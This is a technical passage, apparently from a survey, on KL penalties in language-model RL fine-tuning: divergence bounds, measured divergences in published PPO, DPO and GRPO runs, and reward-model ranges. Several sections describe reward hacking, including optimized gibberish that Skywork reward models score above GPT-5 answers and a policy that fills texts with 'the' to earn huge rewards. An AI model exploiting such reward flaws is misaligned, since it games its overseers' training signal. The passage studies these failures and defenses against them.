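Tilting a pool is an exact solution of the regularized objective for a different base policy, one that chooses evenly among the sampled responses. All the bounds for the optimum hold for this policy, with the pool's own reward range in place of R. Every response has probability 1/8,192, so the divergence cannot exceed

log 8,192 = 9.01 nats,

whatever β is. Averaging over 128 prompts doesn't raise this ceiling.

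The divergence for the real base policy can be much higher. It was 50 nats in the earlier example with a normal reward and β = 0.1. In that example, the optimum's average reward is 10 standard deviations above the base policy's, but the best of 8,192 responses is typically only about 3.8 standard deviations above it. As β falls, the tilted pool concentrates on that response, and both the divergence and the reward stop changing.

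Sampled pools can also miss almost all of the divergence. Suppose the base model passes a checker once in a million attempts and β = 0.04. The optimal policy nearly always passes, and its divergence from the base model is 13.8 nats. But more than 99 percent of pools of 8,192 responses contain no correct answer, so all their weights are equal and D is zero. In the other pools, one correct answer gets almost all the weight and D is about 9.01 nats. The average over all pools is 0.07 nats.

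Averaging 16 pools doesn't solve this, because there is an 88 percent chance that none of them contains a correct answer. In that case the average is zero, below even soft best-of-N's divergence of about 0.065 nats. This doesn't violate Phan and colleagues' log 2 theorem, which only limits how far the average of D can exceed the optimum's divergence. No similar limit applies to how far the average can fall below it.

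A pool can therefore show that the range bound is loose only if it contains the outputs that dominate the optimum. If D is well below log N and barely changes when a developer draws ten times as many responses, that is some evidence that the pool contains them. It is not proof, because both pools would probably miss a reward model flaw that appears once in a billion responses.

Tilting only reweights responses that the base model has already written, which is the larger limitation for predicting a trained model. Aouad and colleagues describe tilting as an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning and leave experiments with trained policies to future work. Actual training may stop far from the optimum, and the model can learn to write responses that were not in any pool.

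## Divergence measured in trained language models

Comparing a training run with the range bound requires the run's β, reward range R and divergence per output. Published reports seldom give all three, but they contain other evidence about whether the penalty, the number of training steps or the reward limited the divergence.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against a reward model of the same size, varying the KL penalty between runs. A separate 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward.

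Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but it leveled off with larger penalties. The paper shows the penalties and divergences only as curves, so its text has no values to compare with R/β.

The penalty did not change the gold reward at a given divergence. A penalized run settled at a divergence that an unpenalized run reached and then exceeded, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

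The idealized mirror ascent described earlier behaves in much the same way. Each step raises the strength s of the tilt by η·(1 − βs), so after n steps

s = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^n)/β,

or simply nη if β is zero. If the reward is normal under the base policy with standard deviation σ, the divergence is s²σ²/2. It grows with n² at first and levels off at σ²/(2β²) after a few times 1/(ηβ) steps. The table gives the divergence in nats for σ = 1 and η = 0.01.

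| β | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 7.7 | 37 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 11.9 | 164 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 200 | no optimum |

Whether divergence depends more on β or on the number of steps therefore depends partly on when it is measured. At the optima in the table, divergence is exactly proportional to 1/β². After 100 steps, however, removing a penalty of β = 0.1 raises the divergence by only a tenth. If a sweep trains every model for the same short time, β could appear to hardly matter, even if the divergences at the optima differ by a factor of a hundred. With a pass/fail reward, no single power of β fits even the optima, because as β falls the divergence stops rising near log(1/p), where p is the base model's pass rate.

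Real runs differed slightly from this idealized model, in which every run follows the same path and the penalty only determines where it ends. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, a penalty raised the score on the reward model used for training but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Some of the divergence in the unpenalized runs must therefore have come from changes that did not raise the training score. PPO also discourages large changes between one update and the next, which they note slows the growth of the divergence from π0 even when β is zero.

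### Sweeps of β in later online training

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* reports a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics problems. The reward depended on whether the model's answer matched the reference string, and the researchers measured the divergence over whole outputs.

With a larger β, the model reached the same training reward at a lower divergence, as in the 2022 experiment. The incorrectly differentiated penalty, whose gradient averages to zero, gave the lowest ratio of reward to divergence at every β. This confirms in a real model that setting a coefficient may not restrain the policy at all. Two correctly implemented penalties, one for each direction of the KL divergence, produced similar curves. The researchers suggest that the two directions are nearly equal when the policy has moved only a little,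 and that they could differ more in longer runs.

These curves show how much reward a run gets for each nat of divergence. They don't show where the run would have stopped, so we can't use them to determine whether the final divergence scales as 1/β or 1/β².

*Learning When to Plan* (2025) tests larger coefficients, using PPO to train a language-model agent to play the survival game Crafter at five values of β from 0.05 to 0.3. At 0.3, the agent stayed too close to the reference policy to learn to avoid invalid actions. At 0.05, it degenerated into making one plan at the start of each episode. The best value was 0.1. The paper compares rewards, plans and invalid actions across these runs rather than KL, but the results suggest that coefficients of this size restrain a policy within an ordinary training run.

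A larger penalty does not always make training more stable. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares GRPO at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04. At 0.04, the responses suddenly became very long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps, then returned to normal. At 0.001, response length was much more stable. If the rewards have a range of 1, the range bound is 25 nats at the larger coefficient and 1,000 at the smaller one, so the run with the tighter bound was less stable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because GRPO's usual penalty has the gradient of KL(π0‖π).

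### Preference optimization

The most useful published divergences come from Song and colleagues, who trained two sizes of Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. Both methods used β = 0.05 and one pass through the preference data. The table gives means over three random seeds, with standard deviations for the divergence in parentheses. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments.

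| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(π‖π0) per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 (4.2) |

With β = 0.05, the bound R/β is 20 nats per unit of reward range R. Song and colleagues do not state the range, so we can't calculate the bound. A divergence of 44.9 nats would exceed it if R were below 2.2, and 69.0 nats would if R were below 3.4. Even then, the result would not contradict the bound, because DPO's implicit reward has no fixed range and its loss doesn't control outputs outside the data.

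With the same β and number of epochs, the larger model diverged 54 percent further under DPO than the smaller one, so β alone does not predict the divergence.

These figures are for whole summaries of at most 53 tokens, so the average divergence per token is at least 0.85 nats for the smaller DPO model and 1.30 for the larger. Training software may log either the total or the per-token figure. The range bound, R/β, limits the divergence of the whole output, so a developer who compared 0.85 with a bound of 20 would wrongly conclude that the model was well inside it.

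HyPO's penalty does imply a bound of its own. Its coefficient, λ = 0.0001, multiplies the KL divergence and is weighed against the DPO loss rather than a reward. The DPO loss starts at log 2 when the policy equals π0, and it can't fall below zero. Any policy that does at least as well as π0 on the combined objective therefore satisfies

KL(π‖π0) ≤ log 2/λ = 6,931 nats.

The measured divergences on validation prompts are less than 1 percent of that. At 49 nats, the penalty contributes only 0.005 to the objective. Yet it lowered the divergence by 18 nats in one model and 20 in the other, several times the variation between seeds, and the win rates rose. Such a small term can matter because the DPO loss alone may not change when probability moves to outputs outside the data.

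Song and colleagues also trained the larger model for five epochs with each method and measured the divergence on 300 validation prompts. They attribute the growing divergence from π0 to overfitting in the extra epochs, and HyPO limited it more than DPO did. The paper plots this growth but does not give values. Since β stayed at 0.05 throughout, the length of training must have contributed to the divergence, as one would expect when the loss keeps falling as the gaps between preferred and rejected answers widen.

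*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests whether quality depends on divergence in DPO and related methods as it did in PPO. With d = √KL(π‖π0), it fits the win rate with the formula that Gao and colleagues used for the gold reward,

d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are fitted constants and b is not the KL coefficient. This fit has half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. The formula peaks where log d = a/b − 1, so beyond a divergence of exp(2(a/b − 1)) nats, further movement lowers quality. The fit can help a developer decide how much divergence to allow, but it doesn't say which β will produce it.

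### Pass/fail rewards with almost no penalty

Many recent reasoning models are trained with rewards from a checker and a KL coefficient of 0.001 or less. With R = 1 and β = 0.0005, the range bound is 2,000 nats, which is loose enough for the policy to collapse onto almost any single answer of ordinary length. Collapsing onto the earlier 200-token text, for example, gives a divergence of 400 nats.

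*AGPO* (2026) compares three small coefficients on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@256 is the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| β | 1/β | Pass@1, MATH | Pass@256, MATH | Pass@1, AIME 2024 | Pass@256, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 77.2% | 96.6% | 30.1% | 76.8% |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 | 76.8% | 96.0% | 29.2% | 76.4% |
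| 0.001 | 1,000 | 76.3% | 96.3% | 28.5% | 76.6% |

On all five benchmarks, raising β from 0 to 0.001 lowered pass@1 by 0.9 to 1.6 points and changed pass@256 by at most 0.9 points. *iGRPO* (2026) likewise found only small differences between coefficients from 0 to 0.001. Its best average score, 70.23 percent, came at β = 0.0001, but the researchers chose zero because it made training simpler.

The formula for the tilted optimum predicts small differences, since at such low coefficients the optimum barely changes as the coefficient falls further. Benchmark scores can't show whether the trained models resembled this optimum, because a policy can pass just as often as the optimum and be hundreds of nats further from the base policy.

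A KL penalty can affect the course of training even when it has little effect on the optimum. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a Gemma model learned to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of its outputs, which measures how varied they are, collapsed early, and accuracy stopped improving. A second run set the penalty coefficient β to 0.005 for 40 steps, then 0.001 for 40 more, then zero. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run stalled. Both runs ended with β at zero, so the final β doesn't bound either model's divergence from the base policy.

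Entropy is not a substitute for divergence, though. The two are related by

KL(π‖π0) = −E_π[log π0] − H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy. If the outputs become less varied but also more typical of the base model, both terms on the right shrink and the divergence may stay small. If the policy settles on something the base model rarely writes, the first term grows and the divergence can be very large.

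Lambert plots the divergence logged during a run without a KL penalty, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained with GRPO for about a million episodes. The divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, a pattern he considers healthy. He reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models also have no KL penalty. In his own project on agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe used β = 0.

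Some of these recipes instead limit how far the model being trained can move from the copy that generated the latest samples. Like PPO's clipping, this constraint restricts each update but does not limit the total distance from π0.

### What holds back a run without a penalty

Dymetman points out that at β = 0 the objective does not depend on the base model. Training still starts from the base model, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this is enough to keep the policy close to it.

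One study trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. It compared the results with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers from another source. At the same accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning runs had diverged less from the base model and lost less of their ability on other benchmarks.

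To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from fixed answers. One method of each kind also used wrong answers as negative examples. Both methods that learned from the model's own samples, with or without negative examples, reached a given accuracy with less divergence than the methods that learned from fixed answers.

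A model that learns from its own samples directly reinforces only the texts it samples. A text with base probability exp(−400) will not appear in any batch at the start, so training cannot reinforce it directly then. This slows the policy's movement away from the base model but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go, because each update changes what the model is likely to sample next. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, the divergence kept growing.

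Shenfeld and colleagues also state a theorem that policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among those that always pass and that the model can represent. If the model can represent every distribution, training without a penalty would then end at the limit of the tilted optimum as β approaches zero, where the divergence is log(1/p).

The proof relies on stronger assumptions than the theorem's statement suggests. It treats each update as keeping the outputs that pass and then refitting the policy to them almost perfectly, but an ordinary gradient step only begins the refitting. Shenfeld and colleagues also caution that neural networks do not in general have the geometry the theorem requires.

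Following the gradient of the pass rate can move a policy further from the base policy than reaching that pass rate requires. Suppose the base policy gives correct answer A with probability 0.6 percent, correct answer B with 0.4 percent and a wrong answer with 99 percent. Each answer has its own adjustable score, probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in very small steps. A correct answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so A becomes more likely relative to B. When the pass rate reaches 99 percent, A accounts for 97 percent of the correct answers, up from 60 percent. The divergence from the base policy is then 4.90 nats, compared with 4.50 for the closest policy with the same pass rate.

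If training continues, B's share goes to zero and the divergence approaches log(1/0.006), or 5.12 nats, instead of log(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats. The gap is small here because there are only two correct answers. With millions of correct texts, the same process could in principle end with a policy that produces only one of them and diverges from the base policy by hundreds of nats. The loss of entropy in the unpenalized database-query run may be a milder case of this.

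An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues also suggests that reinforcement learning does not reach the correct policy closest to the base policy. They trained a small network to label handwritten digits, counting any label with the right parity as correct, and calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the original network's. Supervised training on that distribution preserved more of the network's earlier skills than reinforcement learning did. If forgetting depends on divergence, as they argue, the reinforcement-learning runs must have diverged more than the task required.

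*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) contains a formula that measures such excess. Suppose the base policy passes with probability p and the trained policy with probability μ. Write π⁺ and π⁻ for the trained policy's distributions over passing and failing outputs, and π0⁺ and π0⁻ for the base policy's. Then

KL(π‖π0) = μ·log(μ/p) + (1 − μ)·log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)) + μ·KL(π⁺‖π0⁺) + (1 − μ)·KL(π⁻‖π0⁻).

The first two terms add up to the least divergence that any policy with this pass rate can have. The last two come from shifts in probability among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. For example, raising the pass rate on a prompt from 40 to 70 percent requires a divergence of at least 0.18 nats. If a developer measures 10 nats, the other 9.8 come from changes in wording, length or method that did not affect the pass rate.

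*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO diverged less and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but it gives weaker support for a strict law relating divergence to forgetting. Across all its models, methods and data sets, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, and larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. For their language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report that a quadratic in the divergence explains 71 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96 percent for the digit network. Both papers use KL(π0‖π), so neither directly measures how large KL(π‖π0) becomes.

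Pass/fail rewards may also limit the divergence because they can stop providing a learning signal. When all sampled answers to a prompt pass, or all fail, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves zero for every answer. A reward model usually continues to score some answers above others. The loss of signal under pass/fail rewards could help explain why the divergence in Lambert's example stopped rising steadily, but one curve is weak evidence.

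### Measured divergences beside the bound

The next table lists the coefficients and divergences. The 1/β column gives the range bound in nats for a reward range of 1. A dash means the published comparison gives no figure.

| Runs | Algorithm | β | Reward range | 1/β | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 0.05 | not stated | 20 | 44.9 per output |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 0.05 | not stated | 20 | 69.0 per output |
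| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3 1.2B | PPO | several, plotted | not stated | — | plotted, per output |
| *On a few pitfalls*, Llama 3 8B | KL-regularized RL | several | — | — | plotted, per output |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | GRPO | 0 | 1 | no limit | plotted, as KL(π0‖π) |
| Lambert, OLMo-2 7B | GRPO | 0 | not stated | no limit | plotted |
| *Learning When to Plan*, Crafter agent | PPO | 0.05 to 0.3 | — | 20 to 3.3 | — |
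| *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning* | GRPO | 0.001 and 0.04 | — | 1,000 and 25 | — |
| *AGPO*, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | AGPO | 0 to 0.001 | — | 1,000 or more | — |
| *iGRPO* | iGRPO | 0 to 0.001 | — | 1,000 or more | — |
| *ReToolSQL*, Gemma 4 E4B | RL, β lowered in stages | 0.005 to 0 | — | 200 or more | — |

No row has both a finite R/β and a printed divergence. The only printed divergences are for DPO, to which the bound does not apply. These runs therefore don't confirm the range bound or show how close trained models come to it.

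The bound is a theorem, so an accurately measured divergence above R/β would point to a problem with the training run rather than with the bound. For example, the optimizer may have overshot, or the penalty may have had the wrong gradient.

A divergence below R/β is harder to interpret. The run may have stopped early, there may have been no more reward to gain, or learning from its own samples may have kept the policy close to the base. To find out whether the penalty reduced the divergence, a developer needs a second run with β = 0 and the same data, learning rate and number of steps, preferably with several seeds. HyPO's results show that a penalty can reduce the divergence substantially even when its theoretical limit is more than a hundred times the measured value. Testing how the divergence scales with β would take several values of β and runs long enough for J to stop rising.

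The comparison argument assumes that training does not lower J, which can be checked from the logs of a single run. Suppose training with β = 0.04 raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points and the measured divergence is 10 nats, well below the range bound of 25. The reward rises by 0.3 but the penalty is 0.4, so J is 0.1 lower than before training. The argument therefore does not apply to this run, and something other than the bound must have kept the divergence under 25 nats.

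## Range and tails measured in reward models

Several of the runs in the last section have a known β but no stated reward range R, so we can't calculate R/β for them. A pass/fail checker fixes R at 1, but with a reward model, a developer has to measure the range or impose one.

### Why training leaves the range open

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers with DPO's loss, using the model's scores in place of the implicit rewards. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero or maximum. If one answer is always preferred, widening the difference from 5 to 10 still lowers the loss, from 0.0067 to 0.00005. Song and colleagues use this loss in their analysis and have to assume separately that the reward is bounded.

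Moderate preferences can also add up to a large reward range. Suppose people rank 21 answers and prefer each one to the next 73 percent of the time. Adjacent answers then differ by 1 unit of reward, and the best and worst differ by 20. At β = 0.1, the range bound is 200 nats.

The preference data also give no information about texts unlike those in the pairs, but R covers everything the base policy can produce, including nonsense. The range in a sample is therefore only a lower bound on R.

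### Tails in samples

In an early attempt to measure the tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 2-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, which is the average log of the k largest rewards minus the log of the (k+1)th largest. For a tail that falls like 1/t^a, the estimator settles near 1/a as k varies.

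The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores on the texts by Llama were also approximately normal, and there the Hill estimator never stabilized and the upper tail was lighter than an exponential. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, with one outlier on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimator was near 0.20 for the largest rewards but fluctuated for smaller ones. A stable value of 0.20 would indicate a tail like 1/t⁵. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the texts by Llama because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a random one.

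The Hill estimator depends on where a reward model's zero lies, which is arbitrary, so a single value of the estimator means little. For example, adding 10 to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged but shrinks the estimate, because the largest rewards then differ by smaller ratios.

A sample of 16,000 texts has the same limitation as the pools of 8,192 responses. If the optimum is more than about 9.7 nats (log 16,000) from the base policy, it usually depends on a part of the reward tail that the sample doesn't cover.

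In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Because they scored every token instead of a sample, the measured range is exact for one-token answers to this prompt.

For a 2-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 2, the scores ran from −9.6 to about 4.6, a range of 14.2. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the same developer, they ran from −11.4 to 3.4. The highest score of the Gemma model was about 7 standard deviations above the mean. For 256,000 tokens, the expected maximum is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean under a normal distribution and 11.5 under an exponential one. All ten models had a longer tail toward high scores than toward low ones. These figures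 weight every token equally, but a real base policy would rarely answer with most of them.

A bound can be useless even when the range is known exactly. If the base policy chooses evenly among 256,000 tokens, no policy can diverge from it by more than log 256,000, or 12.5 nats. With R = 14.2, the range bound is below 12.5 nats only if β is above 1.1.

The ten models also used very different scales. The variance of the scores was 12.0 for one 27-billion-parameter model and less than 0.001 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The same β would therefore penalize divergence over a hundred times as strongly with the smaller model, relative to the standard deviation of the scores.

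### Searches for high scores

Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings by repeatedly replacing tokens in a 133-token sequence. By the earlier estimate, the optimal policy would produce their best string most of the time only if β were below about 0.0014. That estimate assumed that the policy's other outputs received no more than the mean reward. The true threshold is lower, because at such a small β the optimal policy would already give more weight to the best ordinary answers. If those scored 1.5, for example, compared with 2.24 for the string, β would have to be below about 0.00055.

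More recent searches have found much larger scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models without a KL penalty to produce nonsense that a reward model rates highly. They ran two versions of the search against each of two Skywork reward models from 2025, one of which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The table gives mean scores over 100 prompts.

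| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Optimized nonsense, first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Optimized nonsense, second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

A developer who estimated the Llama-based model's range from random tokens and good answers would get 20.9. The second search raises this to 47.2. Before training, the same search produced text with a mean score of −18.15, so the average range over these prompts is at least 61.9. At β = 0.1, the increase from 20.9 to 61.9 raises the range bound from 209 to 619 nats. The range could be wider still, because nobody has searched for the lowest scores.

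Scores at one length also don't reliably predict scores at another. In the first search against the Llama-based model, the nonsense scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers when the researchers cut it to 1,792 tokens or fewer. Its mean score jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to above 30 at 2,048. Raising the maximum length of an answer can therefore increase R abruptly.

Whether such text matters to the optimum depends on how unlikely it is under the base policy. Starling's best string had a log-probability of about −10 per token. Nonsense with a score of 43.78 has an advantage of 26.3 over GPT-5's answers. If it were 2,048 tokens long and as unlikely per token as Starling's string, it would dominate the optimum for β below about 0.0013, almost the same threshold as for Starling. But the optimized text is very repetitive, and language models often assign repetition a high probability.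 At −2 per token, the threshold would be about 0.006. It would be higher still if many such strings shared the high score.

Readable text is usually more likely under the base policy, so it needs a smaller advantage. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a policy trained to find responses that one reward model scores highly but that are unlike the base model's usual output. The method searches for responses on which a second reward model disagrees with the first, and keeps those with significantly more disagreement than ordinary responses. Zhang, Huo and colleagues note that this search stays within natural language.

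Searches can only raise the lower limit on R, but the reward model's weights can give an upper limit. Llama-type networks rescale their last hidden vector to a fixed length, √d for d coordinates, and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. A linear layer then computes the score. If v is the vector of this layer's weights, each multiplied by the corresponding gain, then the score's absolute value is at most √d times the length of v. For example, if d is 4,096 and v has length 1, scores lie between −64 and 64, so R is at most 128. The limit on scores holds for every possible input, but it may be far above the highest score any text can reach.

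### Fixed limits on the reward

A developer can also choose R in advance, most simply by making a pass/fail check, scored 0 or 1, the whole reward. R is then 1. Adding a bonus of up to 0.2 for good formatting and a penalty of up to 0.5 for excessive length can raise R to 1.7. The range bound holds even if the check is wrong. A grader that a meaningless phrase can fool still has a range of 1, so the bound limits how far the policy diverges while it learns to use the phrase.

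Clipping a reward model's scores to a fixed interval also limits their range, R. With limits of −1 and 1, R is at most 2, and the range bound at β = 0.1 is 20 nats. Clipping only from above leaves R unknown, but the comparison argument still holds with the cap in place of the highest reward.

Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train Pythia 1B on the unclipped sum of a reward model's score and an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target. The model eventually produced texts full of "the", with rewards above a billion. R was finite because the texts had at most 256 tokens, but dividing a billion by any ordinary β gives a bound too large to be useful. They note that clipping would have prevented this.

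A sigmoid sets limits without a sharp corner. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses

σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)),

averaged over one or more reference answers that the base policy writes to the same prompt. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer y to a reference answer. It lies between 0 and 1, so R is at most 1. In the ideal case of an average over all possible reference answers, the tilted optimum has the same form as IPO's, with the base policy as the comparison policy.

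PAR also allows a tighter bound than 1/β. When both answers come from the base policy, swapping them turns a probability q into 1 − q, so the base policy's average reward is exactly 0.5. No policy can gain more than another 0.5, and therefore

KL(π‖π0) ≤ 1/(2β)

for every policy with J(π) ≥ J(π0), whatever the reward model. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which gives 100 nats. Their training code also penalizes long responses, however, so the reward they actually optimized may have had a range above 1.

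### Limits that move during training

Normalizing rewards with fixed constants, such as a mean and standard deviation measured once on base outputs, keeps the meaning of β constant but does not bound R. With running statistics, the meaning of β changes during training, because dividing rewards by a running standard deviation s gives an effective coefficient of βs. GRPO's division has a similar effect for each prompt. When s falls from 2 to 0.5, the KL penalty becomes four times weaker relative to the original reward.

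Clipping rewards to within one running standard deviation of the running mean gives them a range of two standard deviations at any moment. As the policy improves, the mean rises and the upper limit rises with it, so rewards over the whole run have no fixed range.

Running min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the observed range, which is the highest reward minus the lowest. This puts the rewards of all outputs seen so far between 0 and 1, but the reward of an unseen output could fall outside that interval. The effective coefficient is β times the observed range, so it rises whenever training finds a new extreme.

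Suppose a run with the Llama-based Skywork model starts with an observed range of 20.9 and later produces nonsense that extends the range to 47.2, which more than doubles the effective coefficient. Under the earlier bound for schedules that raise β, a run in which J never falls between changes can diverge by up to 47.2/(20.9·β), or 2.26/β. At β = 0.1 that is 22.6 nats, compared with 10 nats for a reward whose range was 1 from the start.

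### Bounded rewards in practice

Fu and colleagues compared these transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on prompts from the UltraFeedback data set. The table gives results after one pass through the data. The length-adjusted win rate is measured against the starting model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The second score comes from the benchmark MT-Bench and is on a scale from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3 judged both.

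| Training reward | Limits | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | — | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original score | none known | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | none known | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Running clip | moving | 0% | 1.26 |
| Running min-max | 0 to 1 on outputs seen so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | upper limit of 0 only | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 |

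With the original score, the reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed. The log-sigmoid method takes the logarithm of a sigmoid centered on a high-scoring reference answer, so its reward has an upper limit but no lower limit. This method did much better than the running clip but still lost to the starting model. In a second pass through the data, the win rate declined with running min-max scaling but stayed high with PAR.

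A known range was neither sufficient nor necessary for a good result. Applying the sigmoid without subtracting a reference score also gives a reward between 0 and 1, but it performed substantially worse. If typical scores are around 5, for example, the sigmoid is almost flat, so a better answer earns hardly any more reward. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7 percent without any known limit on the scores.

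Some of PAR's advantage may come from a stronger effective KL penalty. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at its center, so for small differences in the original score there, the penalty acts as if its coefficient were 4β. This effective coefficient rises to 22β at a centered score of 3 and about 150β at 5. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score and improved the win rate, and so did lower caps on the reward. A comparison at equal divergence would show more clearly how much the sigmoid itself contributes.

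Fu and colleagues have another explanation, which is that very large rewards destabilize the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. In further experiments with conversational data, PAR prevented PPO's win rate from collapsing with Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1-8B under GRPO, the win rate still fell, but it ended near 62 percent with PAR, compared with 52 with the original reward. With Qwen3-4B, also under GRPO, the original reward did slightly better, at about 84 percent compared with 81.

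PAR also had little effect on a run's peak win rate. Its main benefit was that the win rate stayed high for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### Differences among the best and worst outputs

Bounding the reward discards information. With a hard cap, all outputs that score above the cap get the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the base policy's proportions at every β. A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores but compresses the differences between high ones. For example, centered scores of 4 and 6 become 0.982 and 0.998. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then raises the odds of the better answer over the other, relative to the base policy, by a factor of only 1.17, compared with 485 million for the original scores. Lowering β to 0.005 increases the factor to 22 but also raises the range bound from 10 to 200 nats.

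Clipping a reward can make it wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a clipped reward gives the agent no incentive to take very large gains or losses into account.

Large losses may be the more serious problem. PAR turns a centered score of −5 into 0.007 and a score of −10 into almost 0, so it penalizes a disastrous answer hardly more than a poor one. If one output in 1,000 is disastrous, the expected reward falls by at most 0.0005 from the base policy's average of 0.5.

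A learned reward model's highest scores often contain little information about quality. When Fu and colleagues compared PAR's estimated preference probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's judgments, the two agreed fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a centered score of 1.4. Above that, a higher score was a much less reliable sign of a better answer. In the Skywork results, which are more extreme, the highest known scores went to nonsense.

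This reply doesn't apply to the stock-trading agent, whose profit is real at any size. Kwa and colleagues accept that transforming the reward can be harmless when the reward is not the true goal, and they mention Atari games, where researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. The threshold of 0.8 comes from a single experimental setup, in which the reward model matched the preference labels on only about 70 percent of test pairs. A more accurate reward model might remain informative at higher scores. A developer can test this by collecting human judgments of high-scoring answers, and then set the cap where the scores stop predicting those judgments.
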